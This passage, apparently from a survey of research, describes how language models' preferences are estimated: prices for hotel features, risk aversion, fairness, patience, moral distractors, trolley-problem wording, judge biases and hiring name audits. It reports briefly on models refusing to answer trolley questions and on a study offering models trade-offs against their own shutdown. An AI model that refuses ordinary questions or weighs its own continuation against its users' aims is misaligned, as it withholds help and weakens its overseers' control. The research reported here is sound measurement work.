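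Several smaller models gave no usable estimates. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, and some others seemed to prefer higher prices. The order of the options also influenced the three larger models, though less. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in each dilemma, GPT-4o's value for the view rose from 116 to 365, while its value for club access changed by less than 10%.

The wording of a description had a large effect. The value of club access roughly halved in all three models when the prompt left out that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Adding a few lines about beautiful boats and sunsets almost doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues reasonably warn that hotels could exploit this, but part of the response may be sensible, since a club known to serve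 breakfast is worth more than one the guest knows nothing about.

Information about the user moved the estimates even further. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 in Llama, 8.5 in GPT-4o and 10 in Gemini. When the prompt described a business traveller who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company paid for everything, the value reached HK$9,746 in Llama, HK$12,730 in GPT-4o and HK$92,562 in Gemini. Gemini's figure is so high because price had almost no effect on its choices, which left the denominator of the estimate close to zero, so it isn't a realistic value for breakfast and cocktails.

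The opposite happened with a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so there was no trade-off to estimate, and the other two did so in more than 95% of dilemmas. In both cases the models moved in the direction the user's situation called for, but much further than most people would. Even a student might pay slightly more for a booking that can be cancelled.

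### Risk, fairness and patience

A trade-off rate doesn't have to involve a price. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much expected return a model gives up to avoid risk. They had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, and saw each pair in both orders. Buchanan and Foster assumed the utility

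$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where β measures risk aversion. It is again a ratio of two regression coefficients, one for the expression in brackets and one for expected return.

All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Differences within this range can change which portfolio a model prefers. For example, suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has 10% and 30%. The expressions in brackets are then 125 and 1,000. Compared with the safe portfolio, the risky one gains 5 points from its higher return and loses 875β, so a model should prefer it if β is below 5/875, or 0.0057. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B had a β of 0.003 and GPT-4o had one of 0.007. Given the estimated strength of each model's response, Qwen would choose the risky portfolio about 82% of the time and GPT-4o about 39%. A customer who asks for a portfolio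 without saying how much risk to take will therefore get different advice depending on the model. Buchanan and Foster also changed how much weight Llama 3.1 8B gave to risk by training it towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimated how models weigh their own gain against equality. They used a version of the dictator game in which player A offers player B a share *p* of a sum of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a player who cares only about money offers nothing. The utility function, adapted from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, is

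$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

Here α is the weight on keeping more than the other player and β is the weight on keeping less. When A offers less than half the pot, raising the offer by one percentage point lowers A's share by one point and narrows the gap between the players by two, so A does better by moving towards an even split whenever α is above 0.5.

Most of the ten open-weight models offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 always offered zero and Llama 4 Maverick mostly offered close to zero. Cook and colleagues report their estimates of α as logarithms. Converted back, the estimates range from 1.5 to 3.7 for the other models and come to 0.17 for Maverick. They cite human values of 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β, so most of the models seem much more averse to inequality than people are.

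The exact size of α is less certain than the offers. Any value above 0.5 makes an even split the best choice, so only the spread of the offers can distinguish 1.5 from 3.7, and that spread may have other causes. Some models may also have misread the game as the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4's explanation for an offer of 40% included the claim that offers of 40–50% are commonly accepted, but in this game a refusal benefits A. A model that made this mistake could offer half out of pure self-interest.

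The weight on equality also depended on the role and the story, but the size of the pot made almost no difference. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1% when it advised player A and about 44% when it took A's place. Cook and colleagues then rewrote the game as a currency trader offering a discount to an institutional buyer, with the same payoffs. Offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered exactly zero. People also share less with more distant strangers, so giving less weight to fairness towards an institution isn't necessarily inconsistent, but an α from one version of the game can't be applied to another.

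Cook and colleagues had less success with patience. In their second task, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer every day and must either accept it for good or collect a benefit and wait. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage. For each model they looked for the lowest wage it accepted, *w*\*, and then for the discount factor δ that would make this threshold optimal:

$$\frac{w^*}{1-\delta} = b + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[v(w')]$$

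The left side is the value of taking the job forever. The right side is today's benefit *b* plus the discounted value of facing a new offer *w'* tomorrow. A δ of 0.8 means that €100 tomorrow is worth €80 today.

The average δ mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the prompt. Taken literally, even 0.8 a day is extreme impatience, since it makes €100 in ten days worth about €11 now. A low δ may instead reflect bad calculation, because the prompt told the model to maximize lifetime income and stated the daily chance of dying, and a worker who followed that instruction exactly would discount the future only for the risk of death. Other results support this reading. The smallest model accepted nearly every offer, and several models' estimates of δ changed with the benefit or the average wage, which would not happen if their patience were fixed. Describing the problem as a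 job search instead of the sale of an asset raised δ by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 in Phi 4.

### The same choices given to people

In most of these comparisons, the human figures come from earlier studies with different participants and materials. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) instead gave people and a model the same cases. Participants read two completed life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The 28 basic stories described family, work, friendships and death. Within them, the experimenters randomized income, age at death (60 to 90), year of birth, and sentences about hardship at work and good health. The human data cover 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions, with instructions to respond as a person would.

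Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. This is partly because people's choices are noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time. After separating this noise from real disagreement, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, though each estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

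Predicting people's choices is easier than matching the weights they give to different considerations. When it answered directly, GPT-5.4 responded 1.27 times as strongly as people to income and 1.84 times as strongly to a longer life. Part of this difference arises because the model's choices were less noisy. Dividing one figure by the other removes that effect and gives 1.84/1.27 = 1.45, so relative to income, the model gave a longer life about 45% more weight than people did. It gave avoiding hardship at work about 30% less. With reasoning, both weights were above the human ones, by about 127% for a longer life and 75% for avoiding hardship.

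Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at matching the rate at which they trade years for money. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs depend more on intuition than on deliberation. For the direct answers, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the model's values equal the human ones, but the human estimates are too imprecise to rule out fairly large differences. They also compared human and model values for everything else in the 28 stories, expressed in income. These rose together almost one for one, which is stronger evidence that the model had picked up human priorities in general.

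These results concern GPT-5.4's ability to imitate people, not its own judgment of the stories.

### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists have compared judges' weights in a different way since the 1950s. In the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, a judge can't observe the truth directly and relies on cues, such as a patient's symptoms or an applicant's employment record. Researchers regress the judgments on the cues:

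$$J = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i C_i$$

Researchers fit a second regression for the actual outcomes, or for another judge's decisions on the same cases, and compare the two sets of weights. This comparison can reveal that two judges rely on different cues even when they often agree.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used the method to test whether models weigh cases as an organization does. Their measure is the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights:

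$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}}\cdot\beta_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert\,\lVert\beta_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

If an organization gives evidence a weight of 2 and amount a weight of 1, a model with weights of 4 and 2 has a cosine similarity of 1 with the organization, because the proportions are the same. A model with weights of 1 and 2 has a cosine of 0.8, and one with −2 and −1 has a cosine of −1. Like a trade-off rate, the cosine does not depend on the overall strength of the response.

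The first test used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Each decision was described by 45 yes-or-no features, such as delays or lack of counsel. The similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 near zero. Models with more similar weights also predicted the court's decisions more accurately. When Weller and Barkett told the models which features the court weighed heavily, similarity rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Haiku.

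The second test used historical German credit ratings and five models. Similarity between the models' weighting of factors and the bank's ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models with similar accuracy approved very different shares of applicants. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% and was 52.5% accurate, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% and was 48.3% accurate. Explaining the bank's policy to the models helped little. Disagreement with the bank may be desirable, because its past ratings gave weight to sex and marital status and to being a foreign worker.

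Neither test randomized the cues, so the estimated weights may include the effects of other features, as with the existing stories in *MoCa*. This is a particular problem for the court's weights, because the court decided on full case files, while the models saw only a list of features. The linear equation also captured only part of the court's reasoning. Given one case with a violation and one without, it ranked them correctly about 71% of the time. A low cosine may therefore come partly from a poor estimate of the court's weights.

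### Whether the weights are stable

A rate such as "documents are worth €50,000" is only useful if it stays roughly the same when irrelevant things change. Buchanan and Foster tested this in twelve models, which did well on the basic requirements. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one with a lower return and higher risk. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they nearly always preferred A to C. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score for this consistency, 0.857, and the other eleven models scored above 0.95.

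The models did badly when the two portfolios were identical, and most chose almost entirely by label or position. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the customer gets the same portfolio either way. The same bias would matter if the two options were only nearly equal, because a user sees only one order.

The language models also failed a test of independence from irrelevant alternatives. In the logit model, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what other options are available. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both, the odds shifted in every language model. On their index, where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, a factor of about 1.2.

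Llama appeared stable because it responded weakly to everything. A one-point increase in expected return moved its log odds by only 0.039, compared with 1.48 for Gemma. Dividing each model's shift by this sensitivity gives a disturbance worth roughly 4.1 points of return for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma, so by this measure the irrelevant portfolio distorted Llama's trade-offs more.

Context can change a model's choice without changing how much weight it gives one consideration relative to another. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* with 140,000 choices between standard and premium versions of everyday products. They started from a theory of human choice in which the setting leads people to see a purchase as either a pleasure or a practical task. Seeing it as a pleasure should make people more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. The prompts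 described, for example, a treat after a small reward or an ordinary purchase with no special reason.

All twelve models chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested pleasure, on average more than twice as often. For ten of the models, Sun and colleagues could also measure sensitivity to price and quality. Both sensitivities changed in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type, and both changed in the opposite direction in another 12%. In the rest, only one sensitivity changed as predicted. In the utility equation, the context often added a constant in favour of the premium product, but its effects on the two weights followed no common pattern. In every model, a higher price still made the premium version less attractive, and better quality made it more attractive.

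Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people choose by different mechanisms. They compared the models' 140,000 choices with what the theory predicts for people, not with choices made by human participants, so their conclusion depends on how well the theory describes people.

The most contested weights are those that models place on human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a random utility model to the answers. They reported that a single set of utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also derived exchange rates between lives in different countries, some of which were far from one to one.

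Such rates can sound more extreme than the choices behind them. Suppose the utility of saving *N* people in country *x* is *a* ln *N* + *b*ₓ, where *b*ₓ differs between countries. Saving one person in the favoured country then has the same utility as saving *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*) people in the other, where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. If Δ*b* is 1.15 and *a* is 0.5, the rate is ten lives to one. Yet when the numbers of people are equal, the logit formula predicts that the model will choose the favoured country only 76% of the time. The rate is high largely because *a* is low, which means the model responds weakly to the number of people saved. If *a* were 1, the same preference between countries would give a rate of about three to one.

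Other experiments suggest that models often don't make coherent trade-offs. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?*, Keeling and colleagues (2024) told models that the option with the most points would also cause them pain. Some models gave up points once the described pain became severe enough, as they would if they were trading points against pain, while others avoided even mild pain. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) offered models trade-offs involving shutdown and the loss of computing resources, and found a coherent pattern in only a small minority of model-scenario combinations. A model can therefore have a fairly stable rate of exchange between risk and return but none between other goods, so each rate has to be tested separately.

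## Considerations that should leave a judgment unchanged

A model may weigh documents against money sensibly and still change its advice when the employee mentions the weather. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that the remark's effect on the model's judgments is zero or too small to matter, not just fail to find an effect.

### Testing for a negligible effect

Suppose an experimenter adds a remark about the weather to a random half of the fraud cases, and the share of "report" answers is 1 percentage point higher in that half. If the standard error is 4 points, the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +9 points, so the remark could have an effect of several points that the experiment was too small to detect.

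An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. The experimenter chooses a bound in advance, say 5 points, and tests two hypotheses: that the true effect is −5 points or lower, and that it is +5 points or higher. The effect counts as negligible only if the data reject both. For an estimate *d* with standard error *s*, this requires

$$\frac{d+5}{s}>1.645\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5-d}{s}>1.645$$

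where 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 4, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.0, so the test fails. With a standard error of 1, they are 6 and 4, so it passes. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the bound gives the same answer. The wide interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6 and the narrow one from −0.6 to 2.6.

If about half the answers are "report", a standard error of 4 points requires about 310 answers per version, and a standard error of 1 point requires 5,000. With 50,000 answers per version, an estimate of 1 point would be statistically significant but still negligible by this standard.

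Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used an equivalence test in a conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. If people want a right of appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when a hiring system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10%. The change in its value was not significant, and the 90% interval for the change lay within the preregistered bound of 5 points and also within 3 points. The change in the value of human involvement did not pass the 5-point test. Wang and colleagues point out that choosing the bound requires a substantive judgment that statistics can't supply. A 5-point shift may be harmless in hotel recommendations but unacceptable in decisions about urgent care.

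### Opposite effects that cancel out

A feature's average effect can pass an equivalence test even though the feature matters in every case. If the weather remark raises the rate of "report" by 10 points when there are documents and lowers it by 10 when there is only a rumour, its AMCE is zero.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), later extended to newer models, reports a real example from simulated shopping choices. A model chooses between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Writing that the cheap flight "costs only $200" is supposed to make the price look small. Ten minor changes of presentation, each present or absent, gave 1,024 wordings of the same question. In Meta's Muse Glimmer, the word "only" made the cheap flight more likely to be chosen in 347 wordings and less likely in 429, and made no difference in 248, so an experimenter who used a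 single wording could have reported either effect.

A conditional randomization test checks whether an attribute matters in any way, including in combination with other attributes. Ham, Imai and Janson (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, developed it for conjoint experiments. The null hypothesis is that changing the attribute never changes the distribution of answers, whatever the levels of the other attributes. For the weather remark, the test works as follows:

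1. Calculate a statistic *T* that measures how strongly the answers depend on the remark, including its interactions. Ham and colleagues fit a regression with all two-way interactions and add up the squared differences between the coefficients for the attribute's levels.
2. Keep the answers and all the other attributes as they are, but decide again at random which cases contain the remark, using the experiment's original probabilities. Recalculate the statistic.
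3. Repeat the second step *B* times. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If the remark has no effect, the real assignment is just another random draw, so its statistic should not stand out from those of the other draws. The p-value is valid for any statistic, even one from a regression that describes the answers badly, but a poor statistic will miss real effects.

Ham and colleagues applied the conditional randomization test to an earlier experiment in which Americans chose between pairs of immigrants. The original analysis had found little evidence of a penalty for Mexicans. The average difference between Mexican and European immigrants had a p-value of 0.27, while the conditional randomization test gave 0.042. The second result is modest evidence that origin mattered to some respondents or for some kinds of immigrant.

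When a language model gives the answers, almost any change in a prompt changes the token probabilities slightly, so with enough samples the test will reject the null hypothesis even if the only change is a line break. The test is therefore best used to detect hidden effects, and the researcher then has to estimate their size in each kind of case. Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that an attribute is harmless.

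### Who decides what is irrelevant

These tests measure effects, but deciding which effects are mistakes requires a normative standard, which the experimenter has to supply and defend. Option order and line breaks are easy cases because neither is a reason for or against reporting a fraud.

It is harder to decide whether a user's own moral view should leave a judgment unchanged. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, count it as irrelevant, on the grounds that a model should give the best available arguments whatever conclusion the user prefers. But an employee who says "I think I should report him" may know things about the case that she hasn't mentioned, and she will have to live with the consequences. Her opinion shouldn't affect a model's judgment of whether the billing was fraudulent, but it could reasonably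 affect the model's advice about what she should do.

Whether the order of arguments should affect a judgment also depends on the setting. Order should make no difference in a written list, but in a conversation, a user who objects after hearing the model's advice may be showing that the objection matters to her. Tennant and colleagues treat order as irrelevant in their experiment, but they acknowledge that a user might bring up considerations later to persuade the model.

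Sometimes the task determines which considerations should leave a judgment unchanged. A prompt can tell a model to ignore length when comparing two answers, and the law can forbid an employer from using an applicant's race. The name audits in the next section test whether race affects judgments.

### Distractors and moral robustness

Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in models. They selected 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. To keep the stories irrelevant, they left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could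 excuse someone from ordinary duties. When a story came directly before a dilemma, they put the word "Later" between the two.

Using dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' collection, the researchers measured the probability of following a moral rule as a share of the combined probability of following and breaking it. Unpleasant stories lowered this share most. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, they lowered it by over 30 percentage points on average, even in scenarios with an obviously better option. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it in this model. The largest drop in any model relative to a neutral story was over 10 points, so much of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all.

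The emotional content had a clearer effect in Qwen3 4B. When it judged 500 everyday actions, unpleasant stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" by over 20 points compared with no story and over 15 compared with a neutral one. The model had been given no instructions about the stories, which averaged 941 characters, while the actions averaged 57. The effects were less consistent in longer cases from an internet forum. Gemma 3 4B became 7.1 points more likely to blame everyone involved than with no story, and 4.5 points more likely than with a neutral one.

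The stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, for the everyday actions or the forum cases. Shaw and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test, so this doesn't establish that the stories had no effect. Unpleasant stories did significantly reduce GPT-4.1's rule-following on the scenarios with an obvious answer.

Tennant and colleagues tested four larger and newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Their 48,000 simulated conversations used 200 dilemmas, each with one argument for an action and one against. They varied the order of the arguments, whether the arguments came in one message or separate messages, the user's stated view, and whether the user later added a relevant or an irrelevant remark. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated every model's final advice, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely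 do it). Its ratings matched human ratings exactly in 86% of a sample, but Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been unusually sensitive when rating its own responses.

In all four models, irrelevant remarks, such as a comment about a nice day, changed the average rating by less than 0.20 on this scale, according to an equivalence test. The average shift in Gemini 3.1 Pro was −0.027 (90% interval from −0.040 to −0.014), which was statistically significant but far below that limit. The models did respond to relevant information, and a new constraint moved the average rating by up to 0.66. Claude responded least. In dilemmas about the conduct of AI systems, a new reason in favour of the action moved its rating by only 0.15.

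No model passed every criterion in the study. When users stated a view, the advice of GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models shifted significantly towards it, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, while Claude's showed no significant shift. These averages are smaller than the 0.20 that Tennant and colleagues accepted as negligible for irrelevant remarks, so counting them as failures applies a stricter standard. However, the shifts varied widely between cases, and some reached 1.5. Ratings moved in steps of 0.25, so even an average shift of 0.13 means that some advice stayed the same and some changed by at least 0.25.

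Reversing the order of the arguments switched the advice from one side to the other in 13–22% of cases, and splitting them across messages did so in 10–24%. On average, the models favoured the argument they received last, but this tendency was significant only when the arguments came in separate messages. This may be because the models treated the later argument as a reply to their advice. Some of the switches may also be noise, because Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once and so couldn't measure how often the advice switched between identical runs. They set the temperature to zero, which reduces random variation but doesn't always eliminate it.

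### The wording of the question

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o. In the basic case, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, saving the five requires pushing someone to his death. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the prompt.

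The original prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. It answered "yes" every time when the prompt described the scenario in full, and 99% of the time when the question became "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The low original figure therefore reflected a reluctance to answer, but counting only "yes" answers would make it look like a moral objection. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the full description also asked "Should I".

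In the footbridge case, describing the scenario raised the share of "yes" answers from 2% to 71% in o3-mini and from 5% to 43% in o3, both reasoning models, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 7% of the time on the original prompt and 92% of the time when the question was about permissibility. Those answers could be consistent, since someone can think an act is permissible without thinking they should do it. But GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" to the lever question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may have been biased towards the word "yes".

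GPT-4o answered "yes" to the same prompt 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, although OpenAI's software reported the same model version. An experimenter who runs one wording on Monday and another the following week could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording. Mixing the wordings within each session avoids this.

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Cheung and colleagues reported that language models show a stronger omission bias than people. Omission bias is a preference for causing harm by doing nothing over causing equal or smaller harm by acting. They also found that most of the models changed their moral decision when rewording the question changed which choice "yes" stood for.

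A tendency to say "no" can look like omission bias. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" 30% of the time and "yes" to "Should I leave the lever alone?" 40% of the time. It favours pulling the lever in 30% of answers to the first question and 60% of answers to the second, or 45% on average. On the first question alone, the model appears to lean 20 points from an even split towards inaction, but 15 of those points come from its tendency to say "no". The direction of this word bias also varies between models. In Huang's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna tended to say "yes" to whatever the question proposed.

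Nobody defends letting a preference for the word "no" decide a moral question. Whether a preference for inaction is a mistake is more controversial, because many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The preference is a bias only if they are wrong, or if it is stronger than the difference between doing and allowing harm can justify.

### Cues that sway models as judges of answers

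Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested how irrelevant cues affect these judgments. The study compared seven language models with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. The cues included an invented citation, an emotional tone and a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer.

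A judge that is inconsistent anyway will sometimes change its verdict when a cue appears, even if the cue has no influence. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent the original prompts twice and calculated

$$E = \text{share of verdicts changed with the cue} - \text{share changed on repetition}$$

If a cue changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 9%, the excess *E* is 3 points. A judge counted as biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for *E* lay above 5 points, and as unbiased only if it lay entirely below. Otherwise the result was unclear. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the typed models, but seven of its twelve results were unclear, and in one of the two question sets it changed about one in ten verdicts on repetition.

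The table shows how many judges had a bias for four of the cues.

| Change | Typed decision models (of 8) | 2026 language models (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| answers swap places | 8 | 0 |
| a majority supposedly prefers the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| the worse answer carries a famous model's name | 3 | 0 |
| padding makes the better answer longer | 3 | 5 |

Position changed at most 6% of verdicts beyond chance in the 2026 language models, compared with 37% and 21% in two older ones. Two typed models built on Qwen3.8-27B were more sensitive to a claimed majority than Qwen itself, with excesses of 26 and 27 points compared with 6. The experiment can't show which part of converting Qwen to a typed model caused the difference.

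Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed models, and it also affected the 2026 language models. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in this test reached the correct result, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer. An emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable.

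Adding an invented citation to an answer made the typed models less likely to choose it. Their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. An experiment that put citations only on worse answers would have made this sensitivity look like good judgment. Lukassen and colleagues accept that distrusting a fake source may be sound. Similarly, a claim about what most people prefer could be real evidence when the question is which answer people would find more helpful.

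Most cues mainly changed verdicts that were already uncertain. They flipped 30% of the verdicts that the typed models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

### Dividing the credit for a choice

Changing one detail at a time shows whether that detail matters, but not how much of a choice rests on the facts of the case compared with the rest of the prompt. Mohammadi divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a total that several contributors produced together. The contributors here are the words of the prompt, and the total is the change in the log odds of answering "A" when all the words replace neutral placeholders. The credit for word *i* is

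$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* words and *v*(*S*) is the log odds when only the words in *S* are present. The formula averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added.

Suppose there are just two pieces, the evidence and the answer instruction. The evidence alone raises the log odds by 1, the instruction alone raises them by 0.5, and both together raise them by 2.5. The evidence adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 1.5. The instruction adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its credit is 1. The credits add up to 2.5, and the evidence gets 60% of that.

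In Muse Glimmer, the flight question's two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the credit, counting negative contributions by their size. The most influential piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B. Over sixteen versions of the question, the median share for prices and times ranged across models from 8.6% in Muse Glimmer to 37.7% in Gemma 4 31B.

These low shares don't mean that the models ignored the flights. Only four of the 49 pieces were facts, and the average fact had more credit than a typical other piece. A Shapley value also averages over many word combinations, most of which are fragments that nobody would send to a model and in which a price means little. Removing a price or a travel time from the complete question moved the answer several times as much as its Shapley value suggests. In a conjoint experiment, the instruction is the same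 in every version, so it can't by itself make the answers differ between two prices, although it can make that difference larger or smaller.

Changes to the complete prompt are more direct evidence of a problem. Five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's from 0.438 to 0.531, making the cheaper flight its more likely answer. Mohammadi selected both examples to show that such effects are possible, so they don't show how common the effects are. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, since the blank lines or invisible characters would be the same each time.

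### Facts that the vignette marks in advance

Most of these experiments use short, edited stories. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that the writer has already done much of the moral reasoning for the model by keeping the details that clearly matter, removing the clutter, using loaded verbs such as "steal", and ending with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect a short story to mention only what is relevant. The fraud vignettes have this problem because they mention almost nothing besides the amount, the evidence and the relation. A real message from the employee might bury the documents in a long account of office politics.

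The same expectation makes the distractor experiments harder to interpret. A foul smell may affect a model's judgment because of the convention that stories mention things for a reason, although Shaw and colleagues made this explanation less likely by inserting the word "Later".

Kilov and colleagues tested the objection in two experiments with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models and lay people listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified further information that would help. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of responses without being told which came from a model. On twelve published vignettes, assessors rated four models above lay people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, and its advantage of 0.33 in log odds means that assessors would prefer its response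 to a lay person's about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used twelve unpublished cases with less loaded language and relevant facts embedded among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now did worse than the lay responses at identifying relevant features, with an expected win rate of 41%, and so did Gemini 1.5 Flash (45%) and DeepSeek V3 (47%). GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from the lay responses, and neither did responses from professional philosophers. Kilov and colleagues describe the philosophers as performing on par with lay people, but they planned the sample to detect win rates of about 60%, so they could have missed a smaller advantage for the philosophers.

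The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers selected the best of several human responses to each vignette but used each model's first response. This makes the models' losses in the second experiment less striking, but it can't explain the reversal, because the first experiment used the same selection. Several other differences may have contributed. The new cases were absent from the models' training data, less loaded and more cluttered, and most of the assessors came from Britain instead of North America. Randomly adding irrelevant details to otherwise identical cases would show how much of the reversal comes from the clutter.

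## Audits that change only a name

The law forbids employers from using an applicant's race, so changing the name on an application should not change a hiring decision. An audit study tests this by submitting applications that are identical except for a signal such as a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés in response to job ads in Boston and Chicago, some with names common among Black Americans and others with names common among white Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap in that study at 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

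The callback gap is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of the name. Field experimenters can't send one employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer might notice, but a model can judge both versions. However, a field audit records real decisions by many employers, while an audit of one model measures only that model's responses to the researcher's prompt. If many companies use that model, even a small gap could affect many applicants.

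### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao and colleagues built four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model, run at temperature zero, played a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test compared men and women in 48,048 pairs.

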